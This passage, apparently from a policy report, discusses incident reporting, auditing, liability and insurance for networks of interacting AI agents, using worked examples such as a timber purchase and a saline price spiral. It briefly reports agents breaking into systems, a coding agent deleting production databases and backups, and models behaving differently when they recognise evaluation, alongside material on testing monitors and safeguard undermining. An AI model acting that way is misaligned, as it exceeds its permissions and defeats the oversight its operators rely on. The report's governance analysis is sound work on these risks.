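If each of the 500 firms filed two reports a month of near misses that a person had checked, the authority would get 12,000 a year. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about seven full-time staff. Firms could send these reports in a monthly batch in a standard format, and send urgent notices only for harm that is continuing or could spread to others.

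It is hard to define a near miss in a way that firms will apply consistently. One workable test is whether the event would have caused reportable harm if one more safeguard had failed. Under this test, a wrong payment caught only during a one-day clearance period would count as a near miss, but a malicious message that the agent's filter rejected would not if there were two more checks behind the filter.

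*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI providers settle such definitions before anything goes wrong. It is modelled on the reporting systems of American aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biological research. Firms whose agents trade with each other could do the same in their contracts by listing the events each must report to the other and naming a contact to receive the reports. The list would have to be short at first, because nobody knows yet which near misses between agents predict serious harm.

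### Secrecy and protection for those who report early

An incident report can contain customer data, trade secrets and instructions for repeating an attack. Publishing the details of the Medicare flaw before anyone had fixed it would have invited others to use it. The affected organisation therefore needs the technical details at once, while the public can wait for a summary. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests and requires the state to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

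Secrecy also prevents other firms from learning from a fault and makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the authority acted on what it knew. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason for withholding Australia's full review. That may well be right, but the public has to trust the government's view of its own performance, including the nine days it took to pass on a warning. A fixed date for publishing an edited version would reduce this problem.

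Companies may also stay silent because they fear punishment. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use information a company discloses about a cyber incident. The review recommended exploring something similar for AI incidents and near misses. The parliamentary committee's version would stop regulators from basing penalties on information that a company has to give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could still impose penalties based on their own independent investigations. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not mention such protection.

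American aviation has used a bargain of this kind since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA, which is not the regulator, removes names before sharing what it learns.

The bargain may work less well for AI companies. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing their licence, but a large developer may fear lawsuits and lost customers more than a regulator's fine, and limiting how the regulator uses a report doesn't prevent either. If the rules allowed it, a company could also escape penalties by reporting something it knew was about to come out anyway. Investigators who have read a report also know where to look, so a company may doubt that a later investigation is independent of the report.

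A deadline can prevent some of the abuse. If protection covered only reports made within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have arrived 26 days too late. Near misses could have more generous terms, since they do less harm and there is more reason to want them reported.

Whatever the reporting terms, a report contains only what its sender found and chose to include. Services Australia could compare OpenAI's account of the break-in with its own server records, but for what the agent did with the data afterwards, it had to rely on the evidence OpenAI offered to provide.

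## Who audits a network of agents, and what must an auditor be able to see?

An auditor can look for what an incident report leaves out if the firms involved open their records and systems. When the agents belong to several firms, the auditor may need access to all of those firms at once. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, but each arrangement covers a single developer.

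### Three kinds of audit

An audit before deployment examines the agents and the way they behave together. A monitoring audit checks whether the alarms work and whether anyone responds to them. An incident audit looks for the causes of harm that has already happened. In the timber purchase, each would need different access:

| | Before deployment | Monitoring | After an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
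| Question | Can the agents pay for an unsigned order? | Would anyone notice and stop the payment? | Why did the money leave before a manager signed? |
| Logs | Records of test runs | Past alerts and how staff handled them | Original logs from all three firms |
| Configurations | Each agent's model, instructions, tools and limits, and the meaning of shared terms | Alert rules, thresholds and powers to stop agents | The exact versions and settings on that day |
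| Test environment | A copy of the network with fake money | A safe way to insert test cases | A replay with saved inputs |
| Staff | Engineers and the managers who set the limits | Reviewers and on-call staff | Anyone who saw a warning or changed an agent |
| Who can grant access | Each firm for its own agent, and any marketplace operator for the shared system | Whoever runs each monitor | Each firm for its own records, or an authority that can compel them |

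A monitoring audit needs many test cases. Suppose an auditor plants 30 unauthorised payments and the monitor flags them all. With 95% confidence, the auditor can say only that the monitor misses fewer than about one in ten payments of that kind. To claim fewer than one in a hundred, the auditor would need about 300 planted payments without a miss. The auditor should also check how staff respond to the alerts, because a monitor can pass a detection test even if nobody acts on what it flags. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, an outside test found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and OpenAI widened the system's coverage.

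Rhodes and Kang list what an incident auditor needs, besides the log, to replay an agent's decision: the version of the planning software, the policies in force, the tool descriptions, any random numbers the run used, and saved copies of what the agent received from outside. If the furniture maker's agent chose the timber yard because of a price on a web page, and the page has since changed, a replay without the saved page may lead to a different choice.

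The auditor also needs time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at first had only two days on OpenAI's premises, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had six days in total, but there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the researchers lacked good methods for understanding what many agents are doing together, so more days on site would have solved only part of the problem.

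### Getting access from several firms

In Reid and colleagues' terms, auditors get access most easily under singular governance, where one firm can open everything to them. In federated governance, a marketplace operator can make audit access a condition of entry. In open environments, an auditor without legal powers has to ask each firm separately.

Asking each firm separately works less well as the number of firms grows. If each firm has a 90% chance of agreeing, all three firms in the timber purchase would agree 73% of the time, but all twelve furniture makers in the run on the payment company would agree only 28% of the time. These figures are optimistic, because the firm that suspects it was at fault has the most reason to refuse.

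The firms could prepare before anything goes wrong by signing contracts that name an auditor, list the records each firm must hand over, and set a deadline and a way to split the cost. A licence condition could impose the same terms on firms that wouldn't agree to them. A duty of secrecy for the auditor would help, because the payment company might then let the auditor read logs that it would never show to a customer. The auditor could then tell all three firms that they disagreed about the word "authorised" without revealing anything else in the logs.

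Even with access to every monitor, an auditor can miss a harm that none of them measures. The twelve furniture makers' monitors, for example, might all work without any of them tracking total withdrawals. An auditor would do better to start with a list of possible joint harms and ask, for each, which firm would see it first and what that firm could do about it.

### Testing agents together

In a joint evaluation, several firms connect their agents to a shared test environment and measure the combined result. This can reveal failures that testing each agent alone would miss. Mirto and colleagues point out that agentic systems often fail in the coordination between planners, tools, users and other agents.

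In a joint evaluation of the run on the payment company, a neutral operator might build a copy of the company's accounts with fake money. The twelve furniture makers would connect their agents through an interface that hides each agent's instructions from the other firms. The operator would then send every agent the same false report, let them act, and add up the withdrawals.

Each agent would have passed a test alone, but together they empty the account. The operator can then repeat the test with a cap on withdrawals, a one-hour delay or a different model behind half of the agents. The firms would learn which change prevents the failure before they have to rely on it.

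The number of possible combinations limits how much a joint evaluation can cover. A marketplace with 200 agents has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three, and updating one agent makes the results for 199 pairs outdated. The operator would have to limit testing to the most common combinations and those that could do the most damage.

Agents may also behave better in a test than in real use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier work with OpenAI in which models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. An agent that recognises the money as fake might be more careful than it would be with real accounts. Competing sellers could also break competition law by exchanging information about their pricing agents. A neutral operator could reduce that risk by keeping each seller's data from the others.

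Anthropic and OpenAI cooperated on testing in summer 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. This gave each company's models an outside check, but it did not put the two companies' agents in the same environment. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Those risks are also a different subject from how one company's agents interact with another's.

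### METR's access at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give evaluators "employee-like access". On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR.

METR's six-person team has office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working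 on alignment risks.

METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval, subject to redactions they could dispute.

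### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and assigned each a specific subject to assess.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gives models a reason to undermine their safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, and it can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

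thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further condition on interviews from Apollo's announcement. Apollo can publish an employee's claim, for example that managers ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but they have not agreed on its scope.

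Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and other misaligned behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce can request more access during the pilot and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Internal agents were responsible for both the RubyGems attack and the Medicare breach, so this restriction could keep some of the most relevant findings from the public.

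Goodfire will study the inside of models to help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs. Since this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, it is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

| Evaluator | Scope | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No approval needed | Narrow categories, and METR can object publicly |
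| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval | Part of the approval process |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine safeguards | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Can cover confidential evidence, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | METR publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
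| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transluce controls the report, but it can't cover internal-only models | Can cover non-public information, and Transluce can disclose a meaningful effect |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Goodfire will publish some findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the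 approved list.

The new terms still improve on the old ones. A year earlier, OpenAI reviewed and approved what outside assessors published, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). But thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which may be the most important thing for an outsider to verify.

### Why these arrangements don't reach a network

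All of these arrangements are voluntary, and they cover developers, not networks spanning many firms. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank can't send its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

If Anthropic had built the model behind the payment company's agent, METR could study how that model tends to interpret ambiguous instructions, which could be valuable because thousands of other agents might run on the same model. But METR would have no right to see the timber yard's logs. It might not see how the payment company used the model either, because customer data is off limits.

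Measures to protect trade secrets could make it even harder to audit a network. AI companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators who work inside one lab from working at another at the same time. METR's team at Anthropic already works separately from the rest of METR. An auditor of a network has to compare several firms' records, so a strict version of this rule would make such audits impossible. A reasonable exception would let one team see every firm's logs of a particular incident, but none of their training methods.

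Auditors who check only periodically also struggle to keep up with agents that change every month. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that intermittent oversight under the EU's AI Act doesn't give regulators adequate tools to supervise agents and intervene in their actions. Auditing more often would take more people, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise and money.

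### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments get this expertise from competing private bodies. The government would decide what regulation should achieve and license these bodies to achieve it. Firms would have to hire one of them and follow its rules. The bodies would compete for clients by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government would check their results and could withdraw their licences.

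The government might limit payment agents to one unauthorised payment in 100,000. One licensed body might rely on joint evaluations before deployment, while another might require a live feed of transactions. Legislation would not need to specify either method, so both could change as quickly as the agents do. The FRONTIER Act's plan to license the organisations that assess large AI developers has a similar structure.

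This could suit networks of agents particularly well. If the furniture maker, the timber yard and the payment company all hired the same auditor, it could read all three logs. If they hired different auditors, each auditor would see only as much as its client, unless the auditors' licences required them to share records after an incident. The government would also have to set targets for joint outcomes, because twelve firms could each meet a target for their own agent and still cause a run.

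### When the audited firm pays

An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Under this usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

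For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from ending direct payment.

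Hadfield and Clark reply to this kind of objection that the private bodies would answer to the government as well as to their clients. A lenient body would miss the government's targets and lose its licence, and a firm would gain little by shopping around because all the bodies would have to meet the same targets.

That reply is convincing only where the government can measure the results itself. In Gujarat, someone could go back to the chimney and take another reading. A regulator could count unauthorised payments, but would find it much harder to tell whether pricing agents were keeping prices high or their costs had risen. Where disasters are rare, a lenient body might collect fees for ten years before anyone had evidence against it.

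AI evaluators have so far handled payment from AI companies in different ways. METR takes no money from them and relies on donations and public institutions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

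Refusing payment removes only one source of pressure on an evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry that the company won't invite it back. Assigning evaluators at random would remove that worry, but it would also remove the competition for clients that is supposed to produce innovation in regulatory markets.

The two ideas could be combined if the auditors competed for work from the government instead. Firms would pay a levy into a common fund, and the government would assign an auditor to each firm or group of connected firms. A second body would recheck a sample of the audits, and auditors that had missed serious faults would receive fewer assignments the following year.

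## What do liability and insurance add when no single agent is at fault?

An audit can establish how a loss happened. Liability law decides who pays for it, and insurance spreads the cost. Both work best when someone is clearly at fault, which is often not the case in a network of agents.

Suppose a small sawmill delivers late to a furniture maker, whose agent accurately records the delay on a shared supplier list. A timber yard's agent is instructed to pause orders from any supplier with a recent complaint, so it stops buying from the sawmill. A payment company's agent is instructed to hold money owed to any business whose orders suddenly fall, in case that business is about to fail, so it holds the sawmill's money. Without that money, the sawmill can't pay for logs, misses a large order and loses $90,000.

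Each agent followed sensible instructions, and the sawmill's contracts allow both the pause and the hold. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, where several parties contribute to a harm but none seems responsible enough to blame. Attribution alone wouldn't solve it, because an investigator could trace all three steps completely and still not know who should pay.

### Four ways to assign the loss

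Under a fault rule, the sawmill would have to show that one of the firms had been careless. It would need evidence of what the firm knew, such as earlier alerts that the payment agent was holding money owed to healthy businesses. That evidence comes from the firm's own monitor, so a fault rule can make firms reluctant to monitor. Courts can reduce this problem by also considering what a firm should have known.

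Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the sawmill would still have to prove what caused the loss. That is fairly easy here, because each of the three steps was necessary for the loss. It is harder in the run on the payment company, which could pay nine withdrawals but faced twelve. If any one furniture maker had not withdrawn its money, the other eleven would still have emptied the account. Under the usual test, a firm caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without its withdrawal, so no single firm caused it.

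Courts have sometimes divided the loss in such cases. In 1980, the Supreme Court of California let women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken, recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share because the women could not identify whose pills had harmed them. A similar rule for agents would require records of how much each firm's agents had contributed to the harm. But withdrawing one's own money is not normally a legal wrong, so requiring the payment company to hold more cash would do more good than a lawsuit.

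Joint liability would let the sawmill collect the full $90,000 from any firm that was legally responsible for part of the harm. That firm could then claim shares from the others, so the firms, which hold the agents' logs, would argue over who owes what. If the timber yard were bankrupt, the other two might pay $45,000 each. However, a rich firm can end up paying for everyone, so it may refuse to trade with small ones. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes a US discussion draft that would apply joint liability when an AI system's developer and deployer both contributed to a harm.

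A fourth option is to make the marketplace operator pay and then recover the money from its members. The sawmill would only need to show that the harm arose from dealings in that market, which the operator's records could confirm. The operator could also prevent a repeat, for example by forbidding members to pause orders because of a single complaint. This option isn't available in open environments.

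### Deposits posted by agents

The operator could pay victims from the deposits that Tomašev and colleagues want agents to post before high-stakes tasks. If each of the three agents had posted $20,000, the sawmill could receive $60,000 within days, without a lawsuit, but would still be $30,000 short. Deposits large enough to cover the harm one agent can do alone may not cover the harm several can do together, and small firms may not be able to afford larger ones.

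Software can seize a deposit after a measurable event, such as a missed delivery. It can't easily judge whether holding a payment was reasonable, so a person would have to decide cases like the sawmill's. The operator should also keep the deposits outside the network's own payment companies, because a run on one of them could wipe out the fund just when victims needed it.

### Why a network is not a company

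Company law solves the problem of many hands inside a firm. If five employees' small mistakes combine to injure a customer, the customer can sue the company without working out which employee was most to blame. The company is identifiable and has assets to pay damages. It also chose the employees and can retrain or dismiss them, so making it pay gives it a reason to supervise them.

A firm that runs all the agents in a network is in much the same position. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a leading restatement of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The firm therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada about its chatbot's wrong answers.

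In the sawmill's case, nobody chose all three agents, can dismiss them all, or owns assets that could cover the harm they cause together. Each firm is responsible only for its own agent, not for what the three do in combination. The law could treat the three firms as one company, but each would then be responsible for software it can't inspect, which might discourage them from trading at all. Making a marketplace operator liable is the closest practical substitute, because the operator can at least set rules for everyone.

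### Delaware's companies run by agents

A draft bill from June, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), managed by an AI agent, with capital from a single owner. The AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The form would be available only in a supervised 30-month trial, and not for banking.

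The draft addresses the difficulty of proving what an agent knew or intended by presuming that the agent knows any fact it holds or can derive, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions. The agent would have to keep a signed record of every action.

The owner would not normally have to pay the AIC's debts. This protection would not cover an owner who used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or who let it do business that the owner should have known was outside its stated purpose. The protection would also depend on the AIC having adequate capital at the time of the harmful act. Among other things, its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State would set.

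Suppose that minimum were $50,000, and an AIC with exactly that much to spare had to pay the sawmill $90,000, leaving it $40,000 short. The draft also requires the owner to add money whenever the AIC's capital falls too low, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this could make the owner pay the missing $40,000, which would undo much of the protection. Legislators should settle whether the duty extends that far before they vote.

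The proposal's main advocates are John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the state's partnership with industry, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argue that a legal identity gives victims a defined entity to bring claims against. They also expect autonomous businesses to move offshore if no US state offers them legal status.

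Critics think the plan mainly protects owners. In WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, the law professor David Hoffman called it "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". State representative Frank Burns expects the protection to "encourage riskier models to be used", according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). In *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the law firm Fasken asks whether AICs should also need insurance or a parent-company guarantee, and how officials could verify compliance if an agent can alter its own records.

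An AIC would have to tell its trading partners about its owner's protection before dealing with them, but the sawmill would get no such warning because it was harmed by a deal between others. If all three agents ran AICs, the sawmill could sue three thinly funded companies, and still none would be liable for the combined effect of the agents' actions.

### Criminal liability for failing to prevent harm

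Two other proposals from 2026 would punish companies that don't control their agents. On October 1, US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the news site MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the main federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers who had reason to know that an agent could hack, but failed to build reasonable safeguards, would face civil and criminal liability.

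Existing hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which, as Dickinson Wright point out, is hard to prove against a company that didn't know its agent was breaking into anything. The phrase "reason to know" would make monitoring records important evidence. A record like OpenAI's June 27 alert, which flagged agents compromising an internal service, could help show that a developer had received a warning.

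Australia is considering a broader offence after the Medicare breach. Information Age quotes a suggestion for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has agreed only to consider options for reforming the criminal law.

Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. A company can be guilty if an employee or contractor pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. An equivalent defence for AI would give developers a strong reason to keep good logs and act on alerts. Someone would also have to decide what counts as adequate, perhaps based on the standards that auditors use.

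Neither proposal would help the sawmill. Nobody hacked it, and no single model did anything a court would be likely to call harmful. Criminal liability is better suited to a company that ignores a known danger than to several companies whose reasonable choices together cause harm.

### Contracts that pass the risk to customers

While legislators consider making developers pay, some contracts are shifting some of the risk to customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If the payment company had accepted such terms, it might have no claim against the developer even if the underlying model had caused the mistake.

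Some of this shift is reasonable, because the deployer decides which accounts an agent can use and how much it can spend. But the deployer can't repair the model. If a fault in one model causes small losses at 5,000 firms, the developer could fix it once for all of them, but has less reason to if the firms bear the losses.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) recommends listing what an agent may do alone, what needs human approval and what it must never do. The contract can then assign liability for actions outside those limits and require logs that show whether the agent exceeded them. These terms work when an agent pays $50,000 against a $5,000 limit, but not for the sawmill, whose loss came from three agents that stayed within their limits. The sawmill also wasn't a party to the firms' contracts with their developers,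 so those contracts normally wouldn't bind it.

### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union is about to make it easier for individuals to recover losses from software makers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that the directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product, and an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

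For example, a family's heating agent might turn down the heat when an electricity company's agent announces a high price. A third agent, which should prevent frost damage, assumes the heating is still on. The pipes burst and flood the house. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that the test for a defect now includes risks from connections between products, such as those in a smart home. The family could therefore argue that an agent was defective because of how it behaved with the others, even if it worked properly alone.

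Once the family had presented a plausible case, a court could order a company to disclose relevant evidence, including logs, and could presume a defect if the company failed to comply. Courts may have to decide whether that presumption also applies to a company that never kept the logs. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a product remains within its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can update it. This suits agents, which often change after they are sold.

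Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a business that loses money, such as the sawmill, would have to rely on national law. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped with claims outside product law, but the European Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025 (Ganado Advocates, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

### How insurance could work as a gate

If a marketplace admitted only insured agents, an insurer's refusal would keep an agent out, much as a refused licence would. Insurers would have good reason to choose carefully, because they would pay the claims on the agents they insured. Some already run checks before selling cover. The specialist insurer Armilla, for example, tests AI models for vulnerabilities and reviews the customer's risk management, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Armilla declines to cover some uses,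 including medical diagnostics.

Insurers can also reward safer agents with lower premiums. Suppose the payment company has a 2% chance each year of losing $1 million to a wrongful payment, so its expected loss is $20,000. A check for the manager's signature reduces the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $5,000. An insurer could then cut the annual premium by up to about $15,000, and the company would save money if the check cost less than the reduction. The policy could also require the company to keep the check running and to keep logs that show this.

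To offer such discounts, insurers have to know which controls work. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that insurers have little claims history for losses caused by AI. They may not be able to rely on ordinary cybersecurity controls. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) cites the risk specialist Erin Kenneally, who says these controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company aims to give insurers better evidence, so it benefits from this conclusion. Compulsory incident reports could supply some of the missing data if authorities anonymised and shared them.

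Insurers price only the losses that their policyholders might have to bear. If no law makes the three firms pay the sawmill for its loss, their insurers pay nothing and have no reason to charge more for agents that could cause such a loss.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Different kinds of policy are moving in opposite directions, as Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes.

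| Type of policy | Change | Problem for firms with agents |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Standard wording since January 2026 lets insurers exclude harm from generative AI | A renewed policy may quietly lose this cover |
| Management and professional liability | Some large insurers have sought approval to exclude AI claims | The broadest wording excludes any use of AI |
| Cyber | Leading insurers confirm that they cover security failures caused by AI | Low limits, and there may be no security failure |
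| Specialist AI | Some insurers cover errors and poor performance by AI | Insurers refuse some uses |

The exclusions are not yet universal. *The coverage gap* (aicentral) reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but had no immediate plans to do so. Cyber insurance can also pay less for an AI claim than the policy's full amount. In Infosecurity Magazine's example, a firm with $5 million of cover might receive only $500,000.

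A loss without an attacker is especially hard to claim on insurance, because many cyber policies require an intruder. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. It used valid credentials, so there was no intruder. The sawmill's case doesn't even involve a malfunction, so a policy that covers AI errors might not pay either.

### Losses that strike many policyholders at once

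Insurance depends on most policyholders not having a loss in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 because of its agent. The insurer expects 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, total claims would exceed $13.5 million less than once in a thousand years, so the insurer needs only modest reserves.

Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and their losses come only from a fault that affects every copy. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but it now comes from a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The insurer would need roughly 74 times as much money available, although each firm's own risk looks the same.

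Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to aicentral. Insurers worry more about a failure in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims at once. Some exclude such events from coverage, which leaves firms uninsured for one of the main risks that a network adds to those of a single agent.

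An insurer could limit how many of its customers use any one model, but it would have to know which model each agent runs on. Even with such a limit, Ross and colleagues' results suggest that models from different providers may fail together.

Another answer is a shared fund. In the American nuclear industry, every reactor operator must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. A marketplace could impose a similar duty on its members, giving each firm a financial reason to care about the safety of the others' agents. On the open internet, only governments could make firms join.

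## How do the layers work together, and when do they fail together?

Layered safeguards are vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several safeguards at once. The protection they give therefore depends on how they are connected as well as on how good each one is.

### A price spiral in saline

Six hospital groups buy saline (sterile salt water given through a drip) on the same online marketplace, each through its own purchasing agent. A bag normally costs $2, and distributors have 120,000 bags for sale.

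Each agent may spend up to $60,000 on one order without a manager's approval. Each also has a rule for shortages. If the price rises more than 5% within an hour, the agent orders 10,000 extra bags and offers 10% more than the last buyer paid. The marketplace's licence requires the operator to report any halt in the trading of medical supplies within 24 hours. The hospital groups have 72 hours to add their own records.

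| Time | What happens | Last price |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | One agent buys 10,000 bags and pays extra for fast delivery to a new ward | $2.20 |
| 9:03 | A second agent treats the rise as a shortage and buys 10,000 bags | $2.42 |
| 9:04 | A third agent confuses boxes of ten with single bags and tries to order 100,000 bags, but its spending limit blocks the order | $2.42 |
| 9:06 | The third agent buys 10,000 bags instead, and the monitor flags three price rises in six minutes with no reported shortage | $2.66 |
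| 9:09 | A fourth agent buys 10,000 bags while a duty officer is opening the alert | $2.93 |
| 9:12 | A fifth agent offers $3.22, which trips a circuit breaker set at 50% above the day's opening price. It rejects the offer and pauses all but urgent orders | $2.93 |
| 10:30 | Staff find no shortage and reopen trading at $2, with a temporary limit of 4% an hour on price rises | $2.00 |
| Tuesday 9:12 | The operator's report is due | |
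| Thursday 9:12 | The hospital groups' records are due | |
| Four weeks later | An auditor finishes reconstructing the morning | |
| Three months later | The authority changes a licence condition | |

The spending limit caught one agent's mistake but couldn't stop the spiral, because each of the four completed orders cost less than $30,000. The monitor detected the pattern after six minutes, which was too late for a person to act, since the price rose again while the duty officer was opening the alert. The circuit breaker needed no human action, but by the time it tripped, four hospital groups had paid about $22,000 more than usual.

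The auditor needed records from both the operator and the hospital groups. The operator knew the order of the offers but not why the agents had made them, and each hospital group knew only its own agent's shortage rule. When the auditor replayed the morning with fake money, the price climbed again, but it stopped at $2.20 when the agents had to check the distributors' stock before buying extra.

That check became the new licence condition. The auditor also recommended changing the monitor so that this kind of alert automatically limits each agent to one offer every ten minutes until a person has read the alert.

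### The same morning without the monitor

Without monitoring, the marketplace's circuit breaker would have no price data, so it wouldn't trip. The circuit breakers in the design that Tomašev and colleagues propose also depend on real-time monitoring to trigger them.

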